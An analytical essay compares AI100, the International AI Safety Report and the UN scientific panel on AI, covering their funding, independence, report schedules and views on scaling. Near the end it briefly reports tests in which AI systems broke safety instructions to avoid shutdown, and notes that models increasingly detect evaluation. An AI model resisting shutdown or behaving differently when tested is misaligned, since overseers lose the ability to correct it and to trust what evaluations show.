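Horvitz (2014), in *Reflections and Framing*, traces AI100 to a study of AI's long-term future that he commissioned in 2008–09 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Many of the questions it raised were too large for one study. In early 2014 he proposed a hundred-year programme to Stanford, which accepted it that June. He chose a university because he thought it would be the most stable host. In Campus Technology's *New Stanford AI Study To Last 100 Years* (2015), Russ Altman, a Stanford professor on the first standing committee, said it was unclear what artificial intelligence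 would mean in 50 or 70 years, but called it "a pretty good bet that Stanford will be around".

Horvitz and his wife, Mary, provided the money. In his slides *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2016) describes the study as "endowed to continue for as long as Stanford exists" but gives no amount. The slides also reproduce a July 2014 statement of purpose, which calls for regular studies and for "assessments, recommendations, and guidance". AI100 can therefore recommend policies, which the other two bodies avoid doing.

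A standing committee with rotating members runs AI100 and recruits a new study panel every five years. It invites a panel chair and then works with the chair to choose the other members, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social, ethical issues around artificial intelligence* (2021). The computer scientist Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto now chairs the committee, which draws on sociology, ethics and economics as well as computer science, according to AI100. For 2026 the committee chose Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford to lead a panel of twelve. One of the twelve, Toby Walsh, also served on the 2021 panel; Smith (2021) lists its members in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) 2021 report released*.

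Horvitz, the donor, was an interested party. He worked for Microsoft, which sells AI products, and sat on the first standing committee. In his founding memo he predicted that delays in putting useful AI to work would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people had voiced. The first panel had 17 members, including one of his Microsoft colleagues, and reported in 2016 that it had found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind".

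This deserves limited weight, because many AI researchers would have given the same answer in 2016 whoever was paying, and the same endowment funded a 2026 report that must have been unwelcome to AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, quotes the panel's verdict that AI "is not yet paying its way" and its warning that investment in data centres is straining energy and water supplies.

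A donor cannot normally take back an endowed gift, so neither the Horvitz family nor any government can easily stop AI100. Stanford could, and the study would also fail if good researchers no longer wanted to serve. But secure money removes some of the pressure to improve, because no sponsor has to be persuaded to pay for the next report. Horvitz's plan promised a public archive of reports and deliberations but did not provide for outside review of drafts or declarations of interest. Any demand for such safeguards has to come from the committee or from readers.

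### A report that the UK commissioned

The UK government commissioned Bengio to chair a report on the safety of advanced AI after the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed that autumn. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second full report, which the government published in February 2026, shortly before a summit in India.

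Bengio explains in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the IPCC was an inspiration for the project, but he has far more authority than an IPCC chair. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominate the members of an expert advisory panel, which comments on drafts but does not approve them. The writers have full discretion over the content, and the chair has ultimate responsibility for it. Under the procedures in the UK government's notice about the panel, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), contributors should work towards a consensus, and the report can note any remaining dissenting views. No sentence needs government approval, so the report avoids the all-night sessions that IPCC summaries require.

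Outside experts read the early drafts. A combined draft then goes to the advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society organisations. The 2026 report names 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and about 30 civil society reviewers. Five of the civil society organisations also employed someone on the writing team. The review was therefore less external than the long list suggests, though such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field and colleagues can disagree. The report gives contributors' employers beside their names, so readers can notice the overlaps, but an employer's name doesn't reveal shareholdings, consulting work or grants.

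China has a nominee on the advisory panel, but the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, does not. Many Americans helped write the report, so the lack of a US nominee probably made little difference to its science, though it may matter more to the report's standing in Washington.

The UK has promised to host the secretariat until governments agree on a long-term home for it, and was still doing so in February 2026. Nine of the secretariat's fourteen named staff were from the UK's AI Security Institute, and the other five were from Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. The report is Crown property, but its licence allows others to reuse the text. The UK's pledge protects the report against a gap between hosts, but it also removes any urgency about finding a new one, and a future British government could abandon the pledge without breaking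 a treaty. Bengio and colleagues have so far described their work as a complement to that of the UN panel, which might otherwise look like an obvious successor.

They narrowed the second report partly for that reason. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, while the 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most capable systems. Bengio says the change followed extensive consultation. It also fits the interests of the host, the UK, which renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said the institute would not focus on bias. The timing doesn't show that the government chose the new scope, and the report kept its sections on jobs and human autonomy, which have little to do with security. Still, a sponsor can most easily influence a review through the choice of question, and readers of the 2026 report can't tell how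 much of the narrowing came from the scientists.

### Forty experts and four donors at the UN

Governments had limited control over the UN panel's membership, even though the General Assembly created the panel. Anyone could apply in September and October 2025, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 people for the 40 places, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. His office had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations, and no country could have more than two members. The 19 women and 21 men come from universities, companies, civil society and technical organisations. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

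The UN panel is more independent of governments, but less protected from companies, than the one proposed in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025). Under that proposal, a council of 40 member states could have rewritten a report by a two-thirds vote, and any state on the council could have added a footnote recording its dissent. The proposal would also have barred current employees of companies and governments from the main expert committee, along with anyone earning substantial consulting fees from either. Under the system the UN adopted, no government or UN official approves the findings, but people from industry can be full members.

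The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from the founder of eBay, for financial and in-kind support, and acknowledges that the panel could not have done its work without them. The report doesn't state how much each donor gave or on what terms. The secretariat is part of the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and includes fundraisers and staff from two other UN agencies. Having four donors is safer than having one if a donor stops paying, but these four do not have clearly opposing interests, as carmakers and regulators do at the Health Effects Institute.

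At the panel's first meeting, Guterres told members that they had a few months to settle their methods, form working groups and deliver an assessment (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). Members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The UN had announced that the panel would present its first annual report at a conference of governments in Geneva in July. The panel met that date with a document it called preliminary, and the United Nations (2026) now promises the first comprehensive report in 2027. Outside experts will have more chance to comment on the 2027 report, since the panel describes the preliminary version as a basis for wider consultation.

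The General Assembly could abolish the panel or decline to renew it. It could also keep the panel but let its voluntary funding run out, which would attract less attention. An early test will come in 2027, when governments review the Global Digital Compact, the agreement that led to the panel. The members' terms end in 2029.

### Will scaling go on working?

All three reports discuss whether AI will keep improving as it has. Much of the recent progress came from *scaling*, or training larger models with more computing power and more data. Developers also improve models through further work after this initial training, and by letting a finished model use more computing power on each answer. A report can therefore predict difficulties with scaling without predicting that progress will stop.

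| Report | How recent its evidence is | What it expects |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, February 2026 | Developments during 2025 | By 2030, progress could plateau, continue at the current rate or accelerate dramatically |
| UN panel, July 2026 | Sources dated as late as 1 June 2026 | Progress is rapid and in some areas accelerating; if it continues, agents will soon do tasks that take people days or weeks |
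| AI100, November 2026 | Includes stock market figures for 2025 | Scaling is meeting limits of data and computing power, so progress will depend more on reasoning and better algorithms |

Bengio and colleagues reported in February that more of the improvement in AI was coming from techniques applied after initial training, though extra computing power for initial training still helped. They wrote that shortages of data or energy, among other things, could slow progress, and that AI systems that help with AI research could speed it up. In their summary, they did not say which outcome was most likely. A forecast that allows for a plateau, steady growth and a dramatic acceleration is almost certain to be right, but it gives a minister little to plan around. To make the report more useful, the team drew on new scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

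The UN panel had several more months of evidence and made more definite claims about the present. It cited a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI agents could complete had been doubling every four to seven months. By December 2026 agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the panel's conditional forecast has held up well over its first five months.

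AI100 seems to differ from the other two assessments. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists its twelve main conclusions, the first of which is that scaling is "running into data and compute constraints". Constantin adds that the panel considers new, high-quality data scarce and computing for the largest models too expensive. The panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason.

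The disagreement is smaller than the headline about scaling "running out of road" implies. AI100 ends by concluding that the pace of the past five years has been unprecedented and that, if it lasts, readers should expect just as many surprises in the next five. The Safety Report had described the same move towards reasoning nine months earlier. AI100 adds a judgement that the older method is nearing its limits. That was a doubtful point to emphasise in November 2026, because developers were still getting large gains from initial training that year. Data and computing power were costly, but the cost had not yet slowed the improvement.

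The three bodies also wrote for different readers. A ministry that has to decide whether to test next year's models needs to know how quickly agents are improving now. Someone studying the last decade may reasonably care more about which research method produced the gains. The UN panel gave the most useful answer to the ministry's question, although it had the least time to prepare.

### One year or five

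The task-length trend also gives a rough idea of how quickly a report goes out of date. If the length doubles every fixed number of months, then

growth since the evidence = 2^(months elapsed ÷ doubling time)

| Age of the evidence | Growth if it doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 5 years | 380 times | 33,000 times |

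The Safety Report stated in February that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. After a year of such growth, the figure would be between an hour and a half and four hours, and after five years, between about five working weeks and eight working years. The five-year range is not a forecast, because the trend may not hold that long and covers only software. But even at the slower rate, a five-year-old statement about what AI can do would be useless as a guide to the present.

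AI100's own history shows the same problem. Its second report came out in September 2021. Stanford HAI, which administers the study, wrote in *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI’s promises and perils* that AI had reached a turning point and that its everyday uses and abuses needed attention. ChatGPT appeared fourteen months after the report and had 100 million users within two months. AI100 did not report again for almost four more years. Governments that wanted an assessment had to commission one, and the UK did so in 2023. The 2026 panel warns that its own report "will be out of date by the time you read it".

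A yearly schedule has its own drawbacks. The Safety Report's advisers began planning the second edition in February 2025, a month after the first came out, so the work hardly stops. The UN panel produced its report in about three months and had to leave wider consultation until afterwards. If 40 people with other jobs have to do this every year, many may be reluctant to serve a second term. Yearly reports also encourage authors to concentrate on the most recent changes, and can make small revisions look like reversals.

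AI100's longer interval is better suited to checking whether earlier predictions came true. Each panel answers the same twelve standing questions and compares its answers with the previous panel's, and Horvitz asked in his founding memo how well researchers had predicted advances in AI. The 2016 panel expected self-driving cars, trucks and aircraft to be commonplace soon, but ten years later driverless taxis still operate in only a limited number of cities. It also doubted that anyone would soon build machines with lasting goals of their own. In 2026 the UN panel reported laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. No comparable results existed in 2016, though such behaviour does not prove that a system has lasting goals.

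The Safety Report's short updates are a sensible compromise, because they let the team revise the chapters that go out of date fastest without reopening the whole report. The UN panel plans to use briefs on single subjects in a similar way. A year is about the longest sensible interval between assessments of capabilities and the risks that follow from them. AI100 would be more valuable if it stopped trying to describe the latest models and spent most of its effort scoring its own and others' past forecasts.

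### The argument over the UN panel's independence

A week after the UN panel reported, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not shown how it was independent of industry or governments. All five are researchers at Umeå University in Sweden. Virginia Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so at least one of the critics wanted it to exist. They objected that the public had to take the panel's independence on trust, though they had found no evidence that anyone had captured it.

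They pointed out that the report names its donors but does not state the amounts or conditions, or separate money from help in kind, and that it includes no declarations of members' interests. They found this awkward because the report warns about the concentration of AI in rich countries and firms, yet was paid for by three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth. They also thought it was unclear whether governments could filter the panel's findings, as they can with an IPCC summary.

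Documents the UN had already published state that neither the UN nor its secretariat reviews or approves the findings, and that members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Members also promise not to take instructions from governments. The report adds that staff who helped with drafting answered to the panel on substance. This deals fairly well with the worry about line-by-line editing, but not with disclosure, because readers who cannot see the declarations cannot tell whether anyone acted on them.

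Tucker and colleagues were also right to criticize how the report handled disagreement. The panel's mandate includes documenting where scientists disagree as well as where they agree. The report claims a "broad consensus" and explains that no member "is expected to endorse every single point", but it doesn't identify the points that members disputed. The 40 members come from fields as far apart as robotics and children's rights, so they must have disputed some. The critics proposed that the panel publish its method for reaching conclusions, set out competing views, and use standard terms for confidence, as the IPCC does. Three months was hardly enough to build such a system, but the panel has longer for its 2027 report.

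Two of their other criticisms are weaker. They objected that the panel warns against relying on developers' own safety tests, yet bases its claims about capabilities on developers' data or on "developer-adjacent" evidence, such as the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. That estimate comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and does not sell any. METR needs companies' cooperation to test some models early, which is a reason for care, but this is a different problem from a company testing its own models. More importantly, few outsiders have the access or computing power to measure the most advanced systems, so a panel that rejected such evidence would have little to report.

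They also thought the report gave catastrophic risks more prominence than everyday harms and inequality, and suspected that this reflected the interests of the panel's best-known members. The table of contents suggests otherwise, since four of the eight headline findings are about the concentration of AI in a few hands, unequal access to it, or human rights. The impression may come more from the launch, where Bengio warned that science could not rule out catastrophic harm and Ressa spoke of risks to the species. Tucker and colleagues have a better case when they ask how the panel chose and ranked its subjects, because it has not published a method.

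Their remaining proposals are changes to the panel's structure: a standing committee on conflicts of interest that can exclude members from particular decisions, a common pool for donations, and a barrier between the scientists and the secretariat, whose parent office has its own policies to promote. The committee would cost little, and the panel could start by publishing the declarations its members already have to make. Pooling would make it harder for a donor to link its money to a particular chapter, but the IPCC's pooled fund shows that it would not make the money reliable.

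### Two reports and one chair

The UN panel and the Safety Report share many findings, including that capabilities are improving faster than the means of managing them and that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Governments may be tempted to count this agreement as confirmation by two separate bodies, one British-funded and one global.

Bengio leads both the UN panel and the Safety Report, though, and the two have other people in common. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are members of the UN panel and senior advisers to the Safety Report. The UN had a nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel. Mila, which supplies part of the Safety Report's secretariat, says several members of its community also helped with the UN report. Bengio also co-leads LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, so he has a professional interest in people taking the risks seriously.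 His well-known opinions about those risks would not count as a conflict under the IPCC's definition, but they are a reason to seek other views as well.

The overlap is visible in the text of the two summaries, which both build their advice around an "evidence dilemma", the problem that governments must make decisions about AI before good evidence exists. The Safety Report warns that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work and that waiting can leave society exposed. The UN panel's summary mentions only the danger of waiting. Because the phrase has a common origin, its appearance in both summaries is not independent confirmation.

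The two reports can fail together, just as a single fire can disable several reactor pumps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each report has a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong about some risk, and that half of those errors come from a shared source, such as an assumption of Bengio's or a flawed study that both teams trusted. Both reports would then be wrong at least 1 time in 20, compared with 1 in 100 if their errors were independent, so the second report may add little.

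Both reports reflect more views than Bengio's. The Safety Report's contributors include Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who are sceptical of many predictions about superintelligence, and the UN panel has 39 other members and a second co-chair. Where the two reports agree on a statement, readers can fairly conclude that a large and varied group of experts could accept it, though it is still mostly one group's judgement, drawn from one body of research.

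AI100 offers a better check because it has a different chair, a different sponsor and a panel that its own standing committee recruited. It also concluded that risks once confined to science fiction are now emerging, although its first panel had dismissed the idea of an imminent threat. Its panel read many of the same papers as Bengio's two teams, so this agreement is only partly independent. But AI100 emphasized different points about the state of scaling, so readers at least learned that experts outside those teams saw the evidence differently.
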